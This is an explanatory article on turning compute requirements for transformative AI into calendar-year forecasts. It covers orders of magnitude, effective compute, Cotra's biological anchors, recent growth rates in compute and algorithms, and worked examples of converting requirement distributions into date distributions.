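# Converting orders of magnitude of required compute into calendar years

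## Orders of magnitude, required compute and the rule that turns them into years

A compute-based forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) predicts when a milestone will become achievable by estimating how much computation would be enough to train a system that reaches it, and then the year in which a developer could afford that much. Guesses about the amount needed differ by factors of billions and more, so forecasters state them in powers of ten, which they then convert into calendar years.

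Most later work of this type is modeled on Ajeya Cotra's report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Counting computation

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures the speed of hardware. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

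AlphaStar, a system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train and cost roughly $1 million, by Cotra's estimate. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the data of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP in the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000. The number of OOM between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. A doubling is 0.301 OOM, and Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much compute as AlphaStar, which is 3.7 OOM. The unit is practical because it turns multiplication into addition. If hardware gets ten times cheaper while budgets grow a hundredfold, a developer can buy 1 + 2 = 3 OOM more compute.

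### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Counting FLOP misses algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance as researchers find more efficient methods. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown measured it for image recognition by retraining leading models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 winner, AlexNet. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had, according to Cotra's summary of the result, which is reprinted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on her report.

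Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a stated base year. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the hardware side of these forecasts, frames the gain as how much better a FLOP in year Y is than a 2020 FLOP. If it is ten times better, a run of 10^28 FLOP in year Y counts as 10^29 FLOP of effective compute with 2020 as the base.

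The difference between the two measures can be large. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. He attributed many of the recent gains to algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These models used less raw compute than Grok-3 had in early 2025, so anyone tracking only training compute would have missed the advance.

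A single multiplier is still a simplification. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. He gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves about 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but is worth a factor of four at 10^25. How much such a technique improves the value of a FLOP depends on the size of the run.

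A forecaster can count better algorithms as lowering the compute a milestone requires or as raising the value of the compute available, but doing both counts the same improvement twice. Suppose a milestone would take 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the largest current run is 10^28 FLOP, and algorithms have improved tenfold since 2020. The first method lowers the requirement to 10^34 FLOP, so the gap is 34 − 28 = 6 OOM. The second method counts the run as 10^29 FLOP, so the gap is 35 − 29 = 6 OOM. Applying both adjustments would give a gap of 5 OOM and date the milestone too early.

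### The compute requirement and Cotra's two steps

The compute requirement is the effective compute assumed sufficient to train an AI that reaches a stated milestone. It rests on the premise that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI even with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, which a later report from Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Cotra wrote hers, makes explicit. The definition has to include the milestone because a less demanding one could require less compute. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of the Cotra report, the milestone is AI that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

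Forecasts based on computing power predate Cotra's. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts. Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, which is far more than it takes to run one for a second, and she gave her answer as a probability distribution.

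For her main group of hypotheses the training cost is a product of three terms:

Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second" (the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second). H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to determine whether a change to the model helped. P is the model's number of adjustable parameters, and KP^α, with K and α fitted to existing systems, is the number of effective horizons needed to train it. Cotra centred her estimate of F on 10^16, about ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty, with anything from one second to several years plausible. Because the terms multiply, an error of one OOM in H changes the required compute by one OOM.

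Cotra split the range of H into short, medium and long horizons and added three hypotheses based on other biological quantities. The medians below are from Epoch AI's explanation of the report, and the weights are Cotra's probabilities that each hypothesis describes the sufficient training run that uses the least compute.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | OOM above AlphaStar | Weight |
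|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 9 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within hours or days | 3×10^34 | 11.5 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, feedback over weeks to years | 10^37 | 14 | 15% |
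| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 18 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | – | 10% |

Each row is a wide distribution. Cotra trimmed the low end, reasoning that if an AlphaStar-sized run could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. She set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and discounted the range from 10^23 to 10^27 by less as compute increased. At the high end, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more compute than the evolution hypothesis implies. The weighted mixture of the rows is the requirement distribution, written f(x) when x is the number of OOM above today's largest training run. It puts non-negligible probability on everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, a span of 26 OOM, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report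 on AI timelines*, a largely sympathetic critique.

The second step was to forecast when each of those amounts would become affordable. This depends on price-performance (the number of FLOP a dollar buys), the most that anyone would spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress. Their product is the effective compute available in a given year, and the growth path is the projection of that product over time. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by 2040, for example, is the share of the requirement distribution at or below the path's value for 2040. The calculation assumed that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and that spending has a ceiling tied to the size of the economy. It gave a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, according to Epoch AI.

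She put most of her effort into estimating the requirement and relatively little into affordability, where the critique just mentioned faults her for using single numbers. Her separation of the two lasted longer than her specific estimates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, two later models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, use her method for setting the requirement and add the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

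### The division rule

Once the forecaster has a requirement and a growth rate, dating the milestone is what Astral Codex Ten calls "simple division". Let C be the effective compute of today's largest run and g the growth rate in OOM per year. After t years the available amount is C × 10^(gt). A requirement x OOM above today's level is C × 10^x. The two are equal when gt = x, so:

years to wait = x / g = gap in OOM ÷ growth in OOM per year

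Suppose a milestone would take 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms, and leave aside further algorithmic progress. Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP, so the milestone needs 2,000 times as much compute, or 3.30 OOM more. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, which is 0.70 OOM a year. At that rate, the wait is 3.30 / 0.70, or 4.7 years. As a check, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 625 after four years and by 3,125 after five, and 2,000 lies between them.

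Algorithmic progress adds to g. Astral Codex Ten describes the Cotra problem as crossing about twelve OOM, and cites figures in which raw compute grows 3.6x a year and each FLOP becomes 3.0x more useful each year. In OOM, that is 0.56 + 0.48, or slightly more than 1 a year, so the crossing takes a little under twelve years. With growth in raw compute alone, it would take between 21 and 22 years.

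The inverse of the growth rate, 1/g, is the number of years each OOM takes. It is often handier than g because multiplying it by any gap in OOMs gives the years needed to close it.

| Growth in effective compute | OOM per year (g) | Years per OOM (1/g) | Years to cross 3 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4x a year | 0.60 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 2.5x a year | 0.40 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Doubling every two years | 0.15 | 6.6 | 20 |
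| 1.25x a year | 0.097 | 10.3 | 31 |
| 2% a year | 0.0086 | about 116 | about 349 |

Growth factors are a poor guide to waiting times. Going from 10x to 2.5x a year cuts the factor to a quarter but makes the wait only two and a half times as long. Near the bottom of the table, a drop from 25% to 2% annual growth may look small beside the figures above it, but it lengthens the wait more than elevenfold.

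Sources often report a doubling time instead of a yearly factor. Since a doubling is 0.301 OOM, the conversion is:

g = 0.301 ÷ doubling time in years

The same formula serves for halving times when the thing that halves is a cost, because a price that halves every two years doubles what a dollar buys. Months have to become years first. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. That is 0.301 / 0.75 = 0.40 OOM a year, a yearly factor of 2.5, which matches the factor they give. For the total stock of AI computing capacity, Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds a seven-month doubling, and the formula gives 0.52 OOM a year, or 3.3x. (Neither is a growth rate for the largest single training run, which also depends on how much of the stock a developer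 devotes to one model.)

Growth rates in OOM per year add across factors, unlike doubling times. If price-performance and spending each double every two years, the compute a developer can buy doubles every year.

This form of the rule assumes that g stays constant. If growth slows markedly at some date, one has to subtract the OOM gained before that date and divide only the remainder by the new rate.

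### What the resulting year refers to

Applying the rule to a whole requirement distribution gives a date distribution, p(t), which is the probability that available compute reaches the requirement in year t. Somebody could train the model that year, but the training and its economic effects may come later. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* argues for earlier dates overall, but still allows up to four years for engineering, training and economic effect after the compute becomes available. That figure is its author's guess.

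The AI could also arrive before the calculated year. Epoch AI suggests treating that year as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI by any route, because training one very large model is an unusually brute-force approach. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought that her model overstated the chances of transformative AI in the near term, when unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could cause delays, and understated them in the long term, when researchers would have had time to find other approaches.

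## Estimating how fast compute is growing now

Forecasters estimate the growth of effective compute indirectly, by estimating how fast each of its ingredients is growing in OOM per year and adding the rates. They disagree about which ingredients to include and about the rate of algorithmic progress, which is much harder to measure than growth in spending or improvements in chips.

### The component sum

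The effective compute in a training run depends on how much hardware a developer pays for, how much computing speed each dollar buys, how long the hardware runs, and how far algorithms have improved since the base year. These quantities multiply, so their growth rates in OOM per year add:

g = g(spending) + g(price-performance) + g(run length) + g(algorithms)

Suppose that in one year hardware budgets double (0.30 OOM), a dollar buys 1.5x as much computing speed (0.18), runs get 1.4x longer (0.15) and algorithms become 3x more efficient (0.48). These add up to about 1.1 OOM, equivalent to multiplying the four factors to get 12.6.

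Run length belongs in the sum only if "spending" means the price of the whole cluster of chips. Epoch AI counts only the part of a cluster's cost that falls within the training period, so a run that lasts twice as long on the same cluster costs twice as much. A forecaster who takes growth in training cost from Epoch AI has already counted longer runs and should not add them again.

### Cotra's inputs against the record

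Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest run doubles every two years, and that the compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological hypothesis. She treated better algorithms as a falling requirement, and here they count toward the growth rate instead. With the slowest and the fastest algorithmic progress, the sums are:

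0.301/2.5 + 0.301/2 + 0.301/3.5 = 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.36 OOM a year

0.301/2.5 + 0.301/2 + 0.301/2 = 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.42 OOM a year

That is growth of 2.3x to 2.6x a year. The table compares it with the Epoch AI figures that Astral Codex Ten uses for the following years.

| Component | Cotra's assumption | OOM per year | Epoch AI's figure | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9x | 0.27 | 3.6x | 0.56 |
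| Algorithmic progress | 1.2x to 1.4x | 0.09 to 0.15 | 3.0x | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 2.3x to 2.6x | 0.36 to 0.42 | 10.7x | 1.03 |

Astral Codex Ten gives a higher figure for the old forecasts, saying that Cotra and Davidson both expected growth of 3.6x a year. But John Crox, whose 2025 report card on Davidson's model was the source of the review's comparison, puts that model's original rate at about 2.5x. Cotra's inputs also support 2.5x from 2025 on, which is nearly all of the period her forecast covers.

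The higher figure fits the years before 2025. Cotra projected that the cost of the largest run would rise from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, and double every two years only after that. A fiftyfold rise over about five years is 0.34 OOM a year. Adding her price and algorithm terms brings the total to between 0.55 and 0.61 OOM a year, or 3.5x to 4.1x. This may be where the 3.6x comes from, since the review also calls Cotra "pretty close" on spending, which would be odd if it meant a doubling every two years.

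On either reading, the forecast's largest error was in algorithmic progress. If the old rate was 3.6x, the forecast fell short by 0.47 OOM a year, and replacing the 1.3x that the review reports for algorithms with 3.0x accounts for 0.36 OOM of that. If the old rate was 2.5x, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall and physical compute for the rest. The review's remark that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close is more accurate for the early 2020s than for Cotra's long-run settings, which give 5.6x a year with 3.0x algorithmic progress, only about half of 10.7x.

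Cotra's estimate was too low for two reasons. First, she started from Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition result, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, or 0.23 OOM a year. That is less than half the rate Epoch AI later found for language models. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task: researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains for AlexNet-level image recognition, while many remained at the frontier. Second, she lengthened the halving time, which lowered the rate by another 0.08 to 0.14 OOM a year. She reasoned that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a transformative model, and that such a model might require progress on several separate problems at once. These arguments were sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Cotra warned that she had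 spent less time on this component than on any other.

### Physical compute in late 2026

The newest figures come from Epoch AI, and they differ by a factor of two because they track different things.

| What is growing | Yearly factor | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 0.70 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | 0.48 |
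| AI computing capacity, over the past year | 2.6x | 0.41 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 0.17 |

The spending and capacity figures are from November 2026 and appear in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual pace of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The other rows are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which also reports that the cost of training runs is rising 3.5x a year. We can use that figure to check the first row, because 3.5x more money at 1.49x more performance per dollar buys 5.2x more compute. Of Cotra's physical inputs, the long-run spending term differs most from recent growth, at 0.15 OOM a year compared with 0.54 for training costs. Her price term, 0.12, is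 not far from the recent 0.17.

Compute used in the largest training run is the series that best matches the requirement, which is also defined for a single run. However, the series relies on a few models, and companies disclose less and less about them. Epoch AI estimates that the series grows 4x to 6x a year (90% confidence interval). In July 2026, its largest known run was still Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP. A year of growth at 5x would have raised the record to 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Either someone has trained a model that large without Epoch AI being able to tell, or the largest run has fallen below the trend.

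The compute used to train a single model can lag behind even when a developer's compute budget is growing quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes this to a shortage of time. OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Scaling up post-training on a larger model would have required more data and experiments than OpenAI had time for while competing with other developers, so it used a smaller model. Similarly, Anthropic raised its compute spending about fourfold a year while most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

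Cotra asked what a developer could afford, and a company's compute budget is more direct evidence of that than its finished models are. Growth in compute is the sum of growth in spending and growth in price-performance, measured in OOMs. For Anthropic, that is 0.60 + 0.17 = 0.77 OOM a year, or about 6x. For OpenAI, it is 0.65, or 4.5x. These figures, which lie on either side of the 5x trend, assume that each company gets as much compute per dollar as the average buyer. But a compute budget also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so it grows in step with the largest possible training run only if the share available for one run stays the same.

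The total capacity of the world's chips limits how much compute anyone can use. That capacity was growing faster until recently. Emberson found in January 2026 that it was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year. Growth should slow from there toward 2.5x a year, because a stock eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it, and those additions have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

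A leading developer can grow its compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably still lies outside the frontier developers, so their share can still rise. But a company that held a tenth of world capacity and grew 4x a year while the total grew 2.6x would own all of it in a little over five years. Growth rates for individual companies and the largest runs are therefore the better guide for the next year or two, and the world total should get more weight the further ahead the forecast goes.

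FLOP/s may not be the right unit for measuring this growth. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in the year that computing capacity grew 2.6x, because running agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on FLOP/s. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, requires the model to generate large amounts of text during training. Where reinforcement learning uses much of the compute, FLOP/s may understate how fast useful training capacity is growing.

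### Gains that run out

Part of the growth so far came from changes that a developer can make only a limited number of times, most clearly longer training runs. In a 2025 conversation with Sevilla, a fellow researcher at Epoch AI, Edelman estimated that without longer runs the 5x trend would be between 2.5x and 3x a year. That lowers g by 0.22 to 0.30 OOM. She thought growth had probably already dropped below 5x and expected the slowdown to show within about two years, plus perhaps another year for models already in training to come out.

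Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes less of the growth to run length. It estimates that frontier runs are getting about 1.4x (0.15 OOM) longer each year and will reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. The analysis treats one year as the practical limit. Edelman considers three to six months reasonable, because a developer can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish at about the same time. Each month of training also delays turning the model into a product, which gives competitors more time to get ahead.

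Lower-precision arithmetic is another gain of this kind. A chip performs more operations per second when each number takes fewer bits, and a FLOP count does not include the number of bits. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement over about ten years to low-precision formats, along with a fourfold gain from longer runs and a twelvefold gain in the energy efficiency of hardware. An eightfold improvement is 0.90 OOM, or about 0.09 OOM a year. Developers cannot keep that up, because only two halvings remain between four bits and one.

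Price-performance has also grown unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. A forecaster who measured only the period after mid-2024 would get a rate far above 1.49x a year.

### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 3.0x a year goes back to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen. It covers pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, for models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fitted dozens of statistical models to the data and found that a wide range of rates was compatible with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. That is 0.30 to 0.78 OOM a year, and the gap between those two figures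 is larger than Cotra's entire growth rate.

Several other estimates are close to the same value. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, and 3x a year from a study of falling prices for open models. However, the estimates no longer agree when the definition changes.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | OOM per year |
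|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 0.20 |
| Patel and Han | Data and model design, small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9x | 0.27 |
| Epoch AI | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 0.48 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | Overall, including post-training | 4.5x | 0.65 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Later models that match earlier ones with less compute | 10x (median) | 1.0 |
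| MIRI | The same kind of comparison, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | 1.2 to 1.8 |

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds both the data and the model size fixed, so it leaves out gains from better training text, which seem to be large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better model design as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year.

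The high estimates measure what MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls catch-up progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does something similar and finds individual reductions from 2x to 400x a year, but calls its method "quite unreliable" because there are so few data points. Another reason to leave catch-up rates out of the component sum is that a small model can match last year's leader partly by training on the leader's outputs. That doesn't help anyone reach a level for the first time, which is what a forecast of transformative AI is about.

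The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, found that the innovations it tested together cut the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^15 FLOP by a factor of about 7.9. For models of 2023 size, it estimated a total factor of about 3,360. Over ten years, these gains average 0.09 and 0.35 OOM a year, respectively. Nearly all of the difference comes from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The switch accounts for 72% of the gain in OOM, and its advantage grows with the size of the run.

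This weakens the case for treating algorithmic progress as a separate term. If the benefit of a technique grows with compute, a rate of algorithmic progress measured while training runs were growing several-fold a year includes some of the growth in compute, and it should fall if that growth slows. Patel and Han argue that research on model design mainly contributed by making larger runs feasible, keeping training stable and within memory limits. That contribution is counted as growth in physical compute, and measures of algorithmic efficiency at a fixed size don't capture it.

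### What the 2026 loss data add

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave outsiders new data on the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training begins. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. (This is the same Cotra, now at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.) The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

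Falling loss reflects both physical compute and better algorithms, so in principle it tracks effective compute. Converting it to OOM requires a curve relating loss to effective compute, which OpenAI's data alone do not supply. Under standard scaling laws, each extra OOM lowers the loss by less than the one before. If those laws held throughout, a sevenfold faster fall in loss would mean that the effective compute behind OpenAI's pretraining was growing at least seven times as fast as before, in OOM per year.

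However, the earlier rate may have been unusually low. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation than a lasting acceleration: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within months. In that case, the average over the whole period is a better guide to g than either line. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, not as established. The measurement could also be at fault. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the scores may not correct for this, and that the test set is small. He doubts that these problems explain the shape of the curve.

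Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which releases Anthropic's own loss curve. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Over part of the same period, according to Epoch AI, the best scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. A growth rate derived from loss alone would have missed the gains from post-training and reasoning. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* guessed that overall algorithmic progress was perhaps 4.5x a year and progress in loss alone somewhat below 3x.

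### From components to a single rate

Someone updating an old model can easily count algorithmic progress twice, because the requirement and the available compute may end up with different base years. Suppose they estimate from current systems' abilities that a milestone needs 10^31 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP is 4.3 OOM short. If the old model still expresses available compute in 2020 terms, it multiplies that run by 729 to account for six years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, and the gap appears to be only 1.4 OOM. The error is 2.9 OOM, or about three years at recent growth rates.

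With the base year settled, these are some of the rates that the current evidence allows:

| Physical compute | Algorithmic progress | OOM per year (g) | Yearly factor | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity, 2.6x | Fixed data and size, 1.6x | 0.62 | 4.2x | 1.6 |
| Largest run without longer runs, 3x | Pretraining, 3x | 0.95 | 9x | 1.05 |
| Largest run, 5x | Pretraining, 3x | 1.18 | 15x | 0.85 |
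| Largest run, 5x | Catch-up median, 10x | 1.70 | 50x | 0.6 |

The two middle rows are the easiest to defend for the next year or two. The slowest row uses the growth of the world's total compute, which leading developers have been outpacing, and an estimate of algorithmic progress that excludes better data. The fastest row relies on catch-up. The middle rows give 0.95 to 1.18 OOM a year, so each OOM takes ten to thirteen months. Post-training gains would shorten that, though nobody has measured well by how much. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten it further.

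## Converting a range of requirements into a range of dates at steady growth

The division rule turns one requirement and one growth rate into one date. A forecaster with a distribution of requirements can apply the rule to every point in it. If growth is constant, the result is the same distribution measured in years.

### The rescaling rule

Let t₀ be the starting date. Available compute reaches a requirement x OOM above today's largest run at:

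t = t₀ + x/g

By year t, developers have gained g × (t − t₀) OOM. If F(x) is the probability that the requirement is x OOM or less, then:

P(sufficient by t) = F(g × (t − t₀))

The date distribution is the slope of this curve:

p(t) = g × f(g × (t − t₀))

This is f(x) with years in place of OOM on the horizontal axis. The factor g keeps the total probability at 1. For example, halving the growth rate makes the curve twice as wide, so it must also be half as high.

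Raising every requirement by 1 OOM moves every date 1/g years later, so a spread of s OOM becomes a spread of s/g years. Cotra's requirement distribution covers 26 OOM, which becomes 65 years at 0.4 OOM a year, close to her long-run assumption, and 26 years at 1 OOM a year. Percentiles convert the same way, so a forecaster can translate a distribution by hand, dividing a few of its percentiles by g.

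### A worked example

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives the requirement a normal distribution with a mean of 5 OOM above today's largest run and a standard deviation of 3 OOM. About two-thirds of the probability then lies between 2 and 8 OOM. The distribution is over OOM rather than years because the forecaster is unsure how many times more compute the milestone needs. Suppose also that compute grows by 1 OOM a year, which is within the range recent data support.

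The lower end of this curve extends below zero, where it puts 4.8% of the probability on requirements that today's largest run already meets. Since nobody has reached the milestone, the forecaster sets that part to zero and divides the rest by 0.952 so that it adds up to 1 again:

f_new(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(0)) for x above 0

The new median has half of the remaining 95.2% below it, which puts it at the 52.4% point (4.8 + 47.6) on the original curve. That point is 0.06 standard deviations above the mean, at 5.18 OOM. At 1 OOM a year, the median date is therefore early 2032, about two months later than without the correction.

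| Percentile | OOM above today | Date at g = 1 | Date at g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 2028.8 | 2030.6 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 2030.3 | 2033.6 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 2032.2 | 2037.4 |
| 75% | 7.1 | 2034.1 | 2041.3 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 2035.9 | 2044.9 |

The last column uses the same requirements with half the growth. Every wait doubles, which moves the median about five years later and the 90th percentile nine. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widens from 7 years to 14, although uncertainty about the requirement is unchanged. The probability of having enough compute by the start of 2030 falls from 21% to 8%.

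Slower growth also widens the range of dates, so news that pushes a forecast later can leave the forecaster less certain of the year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told a reader of its blog that another year of data would probably make it slightly more confident if its dates moved earlier or stayed the same, but might make it less confident if they moved later. One reason is that in its model, compute grows more slowly in later years, which the steady-growth example leaves out.

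### Removing requirements that developers have already passed

The forecaster has to repeat the removal as time passes. If growth continues at 1 OOM a year and nobody has reached the milestone by the start of 2029, developers will have passed all requirements up to 2 OOM above the 2027 level, which make up 16% of the original curve. Removing them puts the median requirement at 5.6 OOM above the 2027 level and the median date at 2032.6. After two years without success, the median date is about five months later than before, and the median remaining wait has fallen from 5.2 years to 3.6.

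A sharp cut at today's level assumes that a single run of sufficient size would have succeeded. Developers might need several attempts, or some time to learn how to use that much compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a simulation first released in 2023, therefore reduces the weight on low requirements gradually. It assumes that transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate of once a year when the largest run equals the requirement, and that this rate is proportional to the 0.3 power of the largest run's compute. It then accounts for the eight years the field spent around 10^17 FLOP, the two years around 10^23 and the one year around 10^25 without reaching transformative AI. Under these assumptions, a requirement of 10^23 FLOP loses nearly all of its weight, one of 10^25 keeps about a fifth, and one of 10^28, which the sharp cut would have left untouched, keeps about four-fifths.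 These fractions are not measurements, because Epoch AI chose the exponent only to set how smoothly the weight is removed.

A forecaster who borrows a published distribution should check whether its author has already made this correction. Cotra made it by trimming the low end of her distribution. Davidson, whose report for Open Philanthropy uses her distribution, discards any simulated scenario in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. He then redraws every input except the training requirement, because redrawing that too would count the same evidence twice.

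### Two published cases

In May 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, centred his requirement distribution on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. GPT-4, the largest run at the time, used about 2×10^25 FLOP, which is 6.7 OOM less. Growth of 1 OOM a year from the start of 2023 would reach the median requirement in late 2029.

The same distribution gives a date 13 months later when the count starts in 2027. The largest known run is now 5×10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.7. Four years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year add 1.9 OOM, for a total of 10^28.6 in 2023 terms. The centre of the distribution is now 3.4 OOM away, and 13% of it lies below today's level. Removing that part gives a median of 3.9 OOM, which developers would reach in late 2030. About eight months of the delay arise because effective compute, by this measure, grew 3.3 OOM in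 four years instead of 4. The rest comes from the larger share of the distribution that developers have now passed.

Barnett's own dates were later. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if no war or other large disruption intervened, and his overall median was about 20 years away. He allowed for regulation, slow progress in robotics and the possibility that his model was wrong, none of which the division includes. He also expected compute growth to slow before 2030. Still, the most likely single year in his overall distribution was 2029, which is about the same as the median from the division.

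In his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson divides a gap by a speed to get a duration. The gap runs from AI that can automate 20% of the tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can automate all of them. Because the gap does not start from the present, a forecaster would still have to estimate when AI will reach the 20% level to convert the duration into a date.

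| Davidson's case | Gap (OOM) | Speed (OOM per year) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

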